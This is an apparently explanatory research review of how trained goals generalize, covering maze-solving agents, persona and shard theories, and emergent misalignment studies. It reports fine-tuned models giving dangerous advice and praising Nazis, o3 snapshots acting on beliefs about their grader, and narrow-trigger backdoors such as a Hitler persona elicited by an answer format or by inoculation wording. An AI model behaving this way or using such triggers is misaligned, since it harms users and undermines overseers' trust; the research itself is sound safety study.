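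An experiment with coin flips gives some evidence about these possibilities. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, calculating a probability with dice or planning to poison a city's water supply. Claude completed the message with the result that led to the dice task 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning task 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model gave each result about half the time. The Assistant's preferences can therefore influence what the model writes for the user, which would not happen in a pure predictor of text. This could be because the Assistant's traits spread to other characters or because the network has similar preferences of its own.

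### Longer reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce capable agents without any characters to draw on, as it did with networks that learned chess and Go from random starting weights. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect characters to remain important in language models. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that are already present, and adapting an existing character is simpler than building a new source of goals. Evidence for the first is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

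Longer training gives a network more opportunity to learn something new. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona selection model had not become a worse guide, but they had not measured this. The o3 snapshots that Højmark and colleagues tested acted increasingly on beliefs about their grader, but this does not settle whether o3 learned something new. Reinforcement learning may have given o3 an aim that belongs to no character, or it may have strengthened a familiar character, such as an employee who cares only about performance reviews.

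*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. Pre-training text contains no examples of how a real superintelligence behaves, so the network would have to extrapolate. Training on programming and mathematics might extend the Assistant's values very differently from the way people would choose to develop their own. A commenter answers that people who enhanced their intelligence would have no examples to follow either. Another expects that the traits strengthened throughout training will persist.

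A commenter in the LessWrong discussion describes a more gradual change, taken from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the character remains but training alters what its traits mean. A convenient turn of phrase, for example, no longer counts as dishonest. A forecaster who knew only that the Assistant was "honest" would then make the wrong prediction.

### Predictions about traits nobody trained

Suppose developers accidentally reward a model for hiding its mistakes in spreadsheets. Shard theory predicts that it will hide mistakes in spreadsheets and similar work. If the model has learned a compact rule, such as "make the work look free of errors", it should follow that rule more widely. The persona selection model also predicts other traits common among people who hide their mistakes, even traits that don't make the work look better. The trained model might, for example, become boastful or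 resent criticism.

The theory also implies that developers could change the Assistant by changing what the network reads about AI. Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI improved its behavior. A forecaster who relied only on the history of rewards, or on a preference for short rules, would have no reason to look for this effect.

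Researchers could make such predictions in advance by having the base model write many stories about people who hide mistakes at work and recording the characters' other traits. They could then fine-tune the model on the spreadsheets and test it for the same traits. If the stories predicted the changes better than similarity to the training tasks did, that would support the persona selection model. Repeating the comparison at intervals during a long run of reinforcement learning would show whether the predictions get worse.

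## What small maze-playing agents pursue in new situations

Agents that learn to solve mazes start from random weights and are not trained on text, so they have no characters from text to draw on. Their goals must come from their maze training, as a collection of triggered responses, a short rule or a mixture of the two. Mazes are also simple enough for researchers to count thousands of an agent's choices and then examine the network that produced them. Turner and co-workers looked for shards in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through mazes to cheese.

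### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, varying where the cheese could be during training. For the first network it was always in the top right-hand square, for the second it was somewhere in the top-right 2×2 squares, and so on up to 15×15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the fifth network, trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares.

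When researchers put the cheese away from the top-right corner, the agent sometimes fetched it, sometimes headed for the corner instead, and in certain mazes went to neither place. To find out what the choice depended on, they collected about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. According to this model, the agent was more likely to fetch cheese that was close to the corner, a few steps from the fork, or near the fork in a straight line. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent chooses its moves partly at random.

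Neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes this agent. In the comments on the group's web post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Turner points out that going to the corner region would not have earned full reward in training, because the agent still had to find the cheese once it got there. A two-part rule would have worked: go to the top right, and go to the cheese once it is near. But the post describes one maze where the agent went four squares out of its way for the cheese, and another, with the cheese farther from the corner, where it would not go two squares.

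This is expected of an agent that judges by similarity to past cases. The agent's rewards had all come from cheese near the corner, and it responds less to cheese farther from there. Removing the distance between cheese and corner from the statistical model lowered its accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two distances lowered it by less than a percentage point.

An agent that aims only to reach cheese soon should respond to the number of steps to it, not to its straight-line distance on the screen. Mini and colleagues conclude from the effect of straight-line distance that the sight of nearby cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, as shard theory would predict. However, the two distances usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. The group also ran the analysis on 13 of the networks, including the fifth. A greater straight-line distance made the agent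 less likely to fetch the cheese in nine of them, had no effect in three and had a slight opposite effect in one.

An agent's choices can vary between mazes even if its goals don't depend on context. If it placed fixed relative values on cheese and the corner and disliked walking, it could choose cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. However, fixed values don't easily explain why cheese the same number of steps away attracts the agent less when the cheese is far from the corner. One could add that cheese is worth more near the corner, but that condition describes the training situation, and valuing cheese more in situations like training is how a case-like goal would behave.

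### Redirecting the agent

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of activity, each a 16×16 grid that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven with high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels carry the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the swap changed that move in 11%, so the channels probably carry a little other information too.

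The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, if it was in one of these channels. The agent then often walked to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for spots near the usual route to the top right. One of the researchers guessed that, in the largest mazes, editing all eleven channels would send the agent to the top left corner about half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. Moving the real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

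Another edit subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. This made the agent mostly ignore cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent further into the top right, and the two edits could be combined. The researchers could adjust the two tendencies separately, which is some evidence that they are distinct. However, adding the cheese vector had no effect on cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not make the agent avoid the corner.

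A commenter on the post asked why the channels should count as part of a motive, when they might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. The group's results partly support this reading. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Turner replied that a motive in a network has to consist of simpler computations, and that a signal drawing the agent to a target is part of one. That is reasonable, but then finding such a signal doesn't show how many goals the agent has, because an agent whose only goal was cheese would also change course if researchers changed where it perceived the cheese to be.

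The researchers' other reply is more relevant to the number of goals. Different channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, and editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze. The researchers had not yet worked out how the rest of the network used these channels.

The internal evidence suggests that the agent can probably detect distant cheese even when it fails to go to it. The channels mark the cheese as researchers move it around the maze, yet the agent may still go to the corner. The edits are therefore mainly evidence against a failure of perception, while the behavioural statistics are better evidence that the agent's goals depend on context.

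### The wrong list of features

Other experiments test which property of an object an agent has learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, and the agents seemed to follow colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this result in a simpler maze and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Within each experiment, they changed only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on.

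Most agents chose the yellow gem over a red line. When the researchers made the line green instead, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. An agent following either colour or shape should not have been affected. This is probably because the network receives a picture as three separate images, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and the green image. An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the green image will respond to a green line in the same way, whereas one that uses the red image will detect the gem but not the green line.

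"Go to whatever shows up in the green image" is a very short rule, but a forecaster who tested only colour against shape could still get it wrong, because the feature that matters is neither of these. The result also depended on chance. In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

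### Agents with a training history

Jason Brown and Edward Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's preferences from the goals it had trained on. Their agents moved through random 8×8 mazes, each containing an object such as a red cross. The agent received a reward for reaching the object and a small penalty for each step that didn't reach it.

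Brown and Young trained one agent on each of twelve possible goals, which combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then trained copies of every agent further on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the modelling, they added agents that had trained with a distractor, a second object that brought no reward, which raised the total from 108 to 298.

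Each test maze contained two objects, and the agent could go to either. With an extra colour and two extra shapes that had never been part of a goal, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

Training did not require the agents' choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent with one another. Brown and Young tested whether they were by using Elo scores, the chess ratings in which the difference between two scores gives the probability that one player beats the other. For each agent, they fitted scores to the objects using three quarters of the pairs, then used those scores to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, averaged over all 298 agents.

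This test rules out an agent with an unrelated response to every pair, but an agent with 24 unrelated scores, one for each object, would have passed easily. Because the test averages over 100 mazes per pair, an agent could also pass while choosing differently from one maze to the next, so the test would not detect the kind of dependence on position that Mini and colleagues found.

In Brown and Young's experiments, shape usually affected the scores more than colour. The cross had the most influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the type of image-processing network they used. Langosco and colleagues' agents had preferred colour to shape with another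 network of the same broad type, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered that the yellow line in that game was invisible to the agent about half the time. Neither result supports a general law about colour and shape.

Agents often kept the preferences they learned first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer crosses, but it still favored blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on the red cross favored red more than before, but favored crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the final preferences when the goals shared a feature, but it made little difference when they didn't.

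### Predicting preferences from training goals

Brown and Young's method, which they call latent policy gradients, reproduces these effects without running the agents. It replaces a network's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers. Another list, φ, describes an object, with a 1 for every feature it has and a 0 for every feature it lacks. The agent's value for the object is

v = φ · Sw

The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how fast they come to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects their value for another. If the maze contains only one object, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

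The method then simulates training. It adjusts w in small steps to make the agent more likely to reach its goal, with a bonus for some randomness in behaviour. The size of the bonus is τ, and it stops the goal's value from growing forever: without a distractor, the adjustments die out when v reaches 1/τ. Every step changes w in the direction Sᵀφ, so the result of a full stage of training is approximately

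w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The bracket contains the gap between the target value and the goal's current value, scaled by how strongly the goal's features count. Many settings of w would give the goal a value of 1/τ. Training ends at the one nearest to where it started, so geometrically this is a projection.

If all features count equally and training on one does not affect the others, the matrix S drops out and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is 2, because each object has two features. In this example, the starting values are zero, the target is 3, and an agent trains on a red cross and then on a black cross.

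| | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| After the black cross | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The red cross starts with a value 3 below its target, so its two features, red and cross, gain 1.5 each. When the second stage begins, the black cross already has a value of 1.5 from its cross feature and is only 1.5 below its target. Cross and black then gain 0.75 each. Black gains half the 1.5 it would have gained if the agent had trained on the black cross alone, and red keeps its full value although the agent no longer gets any reward for it.

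The agent now values the red cross at 3.75 and the black cross at 3. If a maze contains both and the agent reaches one of them, it will reach the red cross about 68% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the black one. If the training order were reversed, red would end at 0.75 and black at 1.5. If the second goal had been a black ring, which shares no features with a red cross, all four features would end at 1.5 in either order.

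Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned one signal for food learns little about a second signal that later appears alongside it. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of this kind of learning.

Real agents don't weight features equally. Brown and Young estimated S from the agents' choices. By their estimates, ignoring the starting values, about two thirds of the value from training on a red cross goes to the cross and one third to red. For a red diamond, red gets slightly more than half. The estimates also include spillovers. For example, training on a red cross makes rings less attractive.

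### How good are the predictions?

The method uses the same 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with four variants and random guessing. The table gives the average loss, which measures how far the predicted proportions of outcomes are from the observed ones. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero.

| Method | Predicting training histories left out of the fit | Fitted on one stage, predicting two | Fitted without distractors, predicting with them |
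|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Adds pairs of features, without spillovers | 0.1637 | 0.2009 | 0.1653 |
| No spillovers between features | 0.1786 | 0.2069 | 0.1762 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
| Random guessing | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

The middle column has the most useful result for a forecaster. A model that had seen only agents with one stage of training predicted agents with two much better than guessing. The variant that used only the last stage did worst in almost every comparison Brown and Young made, so earlier goals clearly matter. The order of the goals matters much less, since ignoring it raised the loss on left-out histories by only about 1%.

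Brown and Young report that their method picks the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. This figure treats reaching neither object as a third outcome. Excluding those episodes, which isolates the preference between the two objects, lowers accuracy to 79.03%. Using only the last stage gives 71.69% on the same measure. The method is useful, but it predicts the agent's choices less well than the Elo scores, which are based on that agent's observed choices.

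The variant with pairs of features is the most case-like model of the set, because it can give "red cross" a value beyond the values of red and cross. It ranks in the middle of the table, but it omits spillovers to limit the number of parameters, so the fair comparison is with the simple model that also lacks them. It does better than that model in all three columns, but its loss is slightly higher on a measure that ignores episodes without a choice. The evidence that agents respond to particular combinations is therefore mixed.

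Brown and Young also calculated the lowest loss that any model could achieve on the full data if each agent had a fixed score for every object. It was 0.0921, compared with 0.3679 for guessing. Requiring each object's score to be the sum of its features' values raised the loss to 0.1247. Ten feature values per agent therefore provide nearly nine tenths of the improvement over guessing that 24 object scores allow. These feature values describe most of each agent's preferences, but some preferences are specific to particular objects.

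Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. They trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many symmetrical training histories partly make up for this, which is plausible for the averages. But the histories don't help much to forecast what a single agent will prefer, since the seed alone changed what some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents preferred.

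### Rules that work by resemblance

In the worked example, an agent that looked for the shortest rule could have settled on "go to crosses", which covers both training goals, and stopped valuing red. The formula instead leaves the value of red unchanged, and in the experiments, features from the first goal also kept much of their value. But the second stage had no distractors, so the agent never saw a red object that brought no reward. If a red ring had been present as a distractor, the method would have lowered the value of red. The result is some evidence against an automatic drive to simplify, but we can infer little from it about agents that reflect on their values, which is where Ngo expects systematization.

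The agents apply what they learned about red to shapes that were never red in training. Their choices across hundreds of new pairs are also largely consistent with one another, so they do not have a separate response for every case.

The same formula can also describe judgement by resemblance, so it is compatible with a pure exemplar account. After one stage of training from zero, it gives any object the target value multiplied by a measure of the object's similarity to the training goal. In the worked example, a red ring shares one of two features with the red cross and gets half its value. Adding up the values of red and cross leads to the same predictions as comparing the object with a red cross, so no test of these agents' preferences could show which one the network does. The predictions would differ if combinations of features counted for more than the sum of their parts, but Brown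 and Young's evidence on whether they do is mixed.

The persistence of old values and the cheese network's weaker response to cheese far from the corner give shard theory some support. The theory also predicts that the order of training matters a great deal. In Brown and Young's experiments, order did have an effect when goals shared a feature, but ignoring it would have made forecasts only slightly less accurate.

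## Whether narrow training changes a language model everywhere or only in similar contexts

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write bad code misbehaved well beyond requests for code. The maze agents' training had carried over to new objects roughly in proportion to the features those objects shared with the old ones. If the language model had generalized the same way, it would have misbehaved mainly when asked for code.

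### Insecure code and its controls

"Emergent Misalignment" describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which the assistant always supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The main test was a set of eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would ask for if it had one wish.

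Two control datasets narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on either dataset passed the original tests, so insecure code alone does not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the legitimate request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code, which is also the idea behind inoculation prompting.

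Even these early results depended partly on context. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) recounts that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to evoke coding. The model had become misaligned in general, but more so in situations like those it was trained on.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before publication had not expected the broad effect, which is a poor record for informal forecasts of how fine-tuning generalizes. The same group then produced the effect with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, which many later experiments use.

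### Why the general change may be easier to learn

A model could fit a set of bad medical answers by learning to give harmful advice about everything or only about medicine. The training data do not favour either solution, because every question is medical. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) and found the general one much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to fit the data, and stable if it still fits after small disturbances to those weights.

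The view that training favours compact rules predicts this result. "Give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about medicine", just as "follow instructions" may be simpler than "follow instructions in English". But the narrower rule adds only one condition, and a network that already distinguishes medical questions from others might need few extra bits to express it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice while varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size after lowering it, which can move a network out of a solution it has settled into. No run produced a model that behaved much better on unrelated questions while fitting the training data equally well. This is weak evidence that narrow solutions are rare, because the researchers tested only one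 model on one dataset and varied only the schedule.

There is now a way to measure how far a trait spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models, mostly of seven or eight billion parameters, to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one subject, and then tested them in others. They compared the rate of the trait in the training subject, p_in, with its rate in another subject, p_out, and found that

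Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β describes how strongly changes in the training subject carry over to the other subject. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time will give unsafe advice in the other subject 31% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 90%, the rate in the other subject rises to 61%.

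For each pair of subjects, models of different families and sizes fell close to the same line. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth quite well for flattery (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67). Training for longer or penalizing large weights moved a model along the line but hardly changed the slope.

A trait that spread equally everywhere would have α = 0 and β = 1, making both rates equal. Flattery came close to this, but unsafe advice did not, and its slope varied with the subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues could also lower the slope by training only three consecutive layers near the end of the network. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Models can therefore learn bad advice in one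 subject with less spillover into others, though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually achieve this.

### Features for a toxic character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which is evidence for the persona selection model, in a large set of experiments at OpenAI. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they generated correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of the areas made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect is not just a loss of that training.

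Wang and colleagues also rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned. Reinforcement learning supplies one number per answer, far less information than a written example contains, so they infer that the network probably already had a representation of broad misalignment. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as a "bad boy" or as one of the characters that users invent to get around safety rules.

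To find the features responsible, the researchers selected the 1,000 out of 2.1 million whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning. They strengthened these one at a time and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. The toxic persona feature had the largest effect, and several of the others respond to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though behavioural tests showed no misalignment at that level.

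However, the fine-tuned models did not all take on the same character. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning also suppresses features related to the assistant's identity and to safety, so part of the change may come from weakening the usual character rather than introducing a new one.

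Retraining the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code brought it back to almost normal answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced its misalignment rate to 0.5%. But by the end of retraining, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so more of the specific habit remained after the general misbehaviour had largely gone.

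Such quick recoveries may be partly an artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the answers had similar lengths but the same content as before, the models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned.

### Misalignment that fades with distance

The strongest challenge to the idea of a general switch to an evil character comes from measurements of similarity. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran 822 real users' prompts through a model before fine-tuning and measured how far its internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

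Answers became less evil as prompts got further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For models that had not been fine-tuned, the correlation was only −0.07. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, so −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. In three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. This was not true of the fourth dataset, insecure code, where distance still mattered.

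This is what exemplar bias would look like in a language model, with similarity measured by the network's own representations. A person may not be able to judge that similarity by reading the prompts. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, its meaning stayed much the same, but its evil scores varied widely, and distance did not predict which additions would raise them.

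The form of the training data also mattered. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a function returned the advice, and did the reverse with insecure code. On average, the code version produced about half as much misalignment. This agrees with Vetter and colleagues' finding that the structure of responses matters, and it is hard to reconcile with the persona view for the same reason.

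They also tested whether different datasets activate the same tendency toward evil. After training on bad medical advice, OLMo-3.1-32B gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction in the network's activity that distinguished these answers cut the rate to 1.30%. But when they instead removed the corresponding direction found in a copy trained on insecure code, the medical-advice model's rate rose to 15.28%. If both copies had adopted the same evil character, the second edit should also have lowered the rate.

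Finally, they skipped the fine-tuning and told models to act evil. The correlation between distance and evil almost disappeared when averaged over four models, so they conclude that emergent misalignment differs from a change of persona. But the correlation varied widely between models, with −0.66 for OLMo and +0.69 for Gemma. An instruction to be evil also applies to the whole conversation, whereas fine-tuning may only make an evil character more likely, so the usual Assistant may still answer prompts far from the training data. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a uniform switch than against a change of persona.

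Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. Neither a persona nor a rule about harm easily explains this result. Training on unfamiliar text might erode a model's earlier safety training even when nothing in the text is malicious.

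### Fish recipes and Python strings

When training data includes bad examples, they are usually a small amount mixed into a large amount of harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues studied such mixtures and found conditional misalignment, which is emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt shares cues with the training data.

In their clearest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe to eat. The share of fish recipes varied from 10% to 30%. The researchers then asked the models the eight standard questions, along with versions that mentioned fish or the sea. The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard versions. With 20% fish recipes in the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who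 wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, though neither had asked for a recipe.

Another experiment trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat. Some test questions came with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python string, which makes any question look a little like the coding tasks. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, the rate of misaligned answers under this instruction reached 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Without the instruction, the rates never exceeded 0.4% and 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

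The overall rate of misaligned answers under the coding instruction rose with the share of insecure code, but the rate for some individual questions did not. For example, when GPT-4o was asked for its one wish, it could be more misaligned at a moderate share than at a high one. The researchers trained additional copies to check that this was not chance. So even someone who knows the share of insecure code and the instruction can predict the average better than the answer to a particular question.

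| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% chat | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
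| GPT-4o, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 0.3% |

The cues and some details of scoring differ between the rows, so only large differences are informative. Training on harmless chat after the bad code worked far better than the paper's general warning might suggest. The remaining rate under the coding instruction was 0.41%, which is very low but still about ten times the rate without that instruction. Most of what remained came from two of the eight questions.

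In one of their original controls, Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching. But GPT-4.1 trained on such code does show broad misalignment when the prompt says that the user is preparing materials for a class, and a control trained on secure code does not. An innocent reason in the training data may therefore limit the misbehaviour to prompts that mention such a reason, although GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

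### Broad behaviour behind a narrow trigger

A model can behave normally in almost every conversation and yet, given a trivial cue, misbehave on subjects that its fine-tuning never touched. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025), the source of the experiments with bird names and the Terminator, contains an especially clear case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and on 90 questions and answers with details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each of the 90 questions included a request for an unusual answer format.

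Dubiński and colleagues report that when prompted in that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. It behaved normally without the format. The model must have combined the clues and drawn on what it had read about Hitler, because a rule that covered only the 90 answers would not produce political views.

Dubiński and colleagues explain such cases by dividing the effect of fine-tuning into two parts, a general shift in behaviour and a shift that depends on context. A simple formula shows how the training mixture could determine the balance between them. Let the probability of misbehaviour be eˢ / (1 + eˢ), with

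s = u + k · c

where u is the general tendency, c measures how much the prompt resembles the bad training data, from 0 to 1, and k is the strength of the link between that resemblance and misbehaviour. Suppose that u starts at −4 and k at 0, so the model misbehaves about 2% of the time everywhere, and that fine-tuning has to raise s to 4 on the bad examples.

If all the data are bad, c is 1 in every example, and training determines only the sum of u and k. If the two rise by equal amounts, u ends at 0 and k at 4, and the model misbehaves half the time even on prompts that don't resemble the training data. If the training data also include ordinary chat, where c is 0 and the model must keep behaving well, u stays at −4 and k has to rise to 8. The model still misbehaves 98% of the time on the bad examples but only 2% of the time on ordinary prompts. On a prompt with a quarter of the cue, s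 is −2 and the model misbehaves 12% of the time.

The formula describes when the model misbehaves but not what it does. The behaviour probably depends on representations learned in pre-training, such as the toxic persona, which already connect bad code with bad advice and contempt for people. A cue can activate such a representation just as an instruction can. Some direct evidence for this kind of reuse comes from models that switch languages in response to a trigger. Lasnier and colleagues found that the parts of the network that respond to the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language.

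Shard theory explains the trigger well but, as with cheating and sabotage, has more trouble explaining the content. The persona selection model explains the content well but needs an extra assumption about why the character appears only near certain cues. A compact rule such as "be malicious if the prompt looks like code" could explain both, but the researchers would have had to know the condition in advance to predict anything from it.

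### Inoculation and its side effects

Inoculation prompting means using prompts that request or excuse the bad behaviour during training. If this stops a model from inferring a bad character, misalignment should disappear. If it also teaches the model that bad behaviour goes with a certain kind of prompt, the misalignment should return when that kind of prompt is used again. The experiments support both predictions.

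Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every task. Tan and colleagues had earlier shown that adding such an instruction during training reduces misalignment on standard questions. But the models Dubiński and colleagues trained also gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking" or "direct" and "honest", and more often when encouraged to be politically incorrect. None of these instructions had that effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

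For the Hitler data, the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Training with this prompt suppressed the claim to be Hitler in nine of ten runs, as long as no instruction preceded the question. When the inoculation prompt preceded the question, the same models claimed to be Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models that had received no inoculation. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the claim in many runs. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, worked much better, and only very similar wording undid its effect.

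If a model had understood the inoculation prompt as a reason for its behaviour, it should not respond to the opposite instruction in the same way. The trigger seems to work partly through shared words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar effect with an invented word that marks a "quarantine" setting. Prompts containing the word raised misalignment, often even when they negated it. However, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in the network's internal activity predicts how strongly a prompt restores the suppressed behaviour better than textual similarity does.

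Inoculation prompting works better when training is closer to how developers use it. In reinforcement learning, models usually learn from their own answers, whereas many fine-tuning experiments use answers written by another model. When GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions falsely from its own inoculated answers, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time if its training answers included reasoning and 6.3% if the researchers had removed it.

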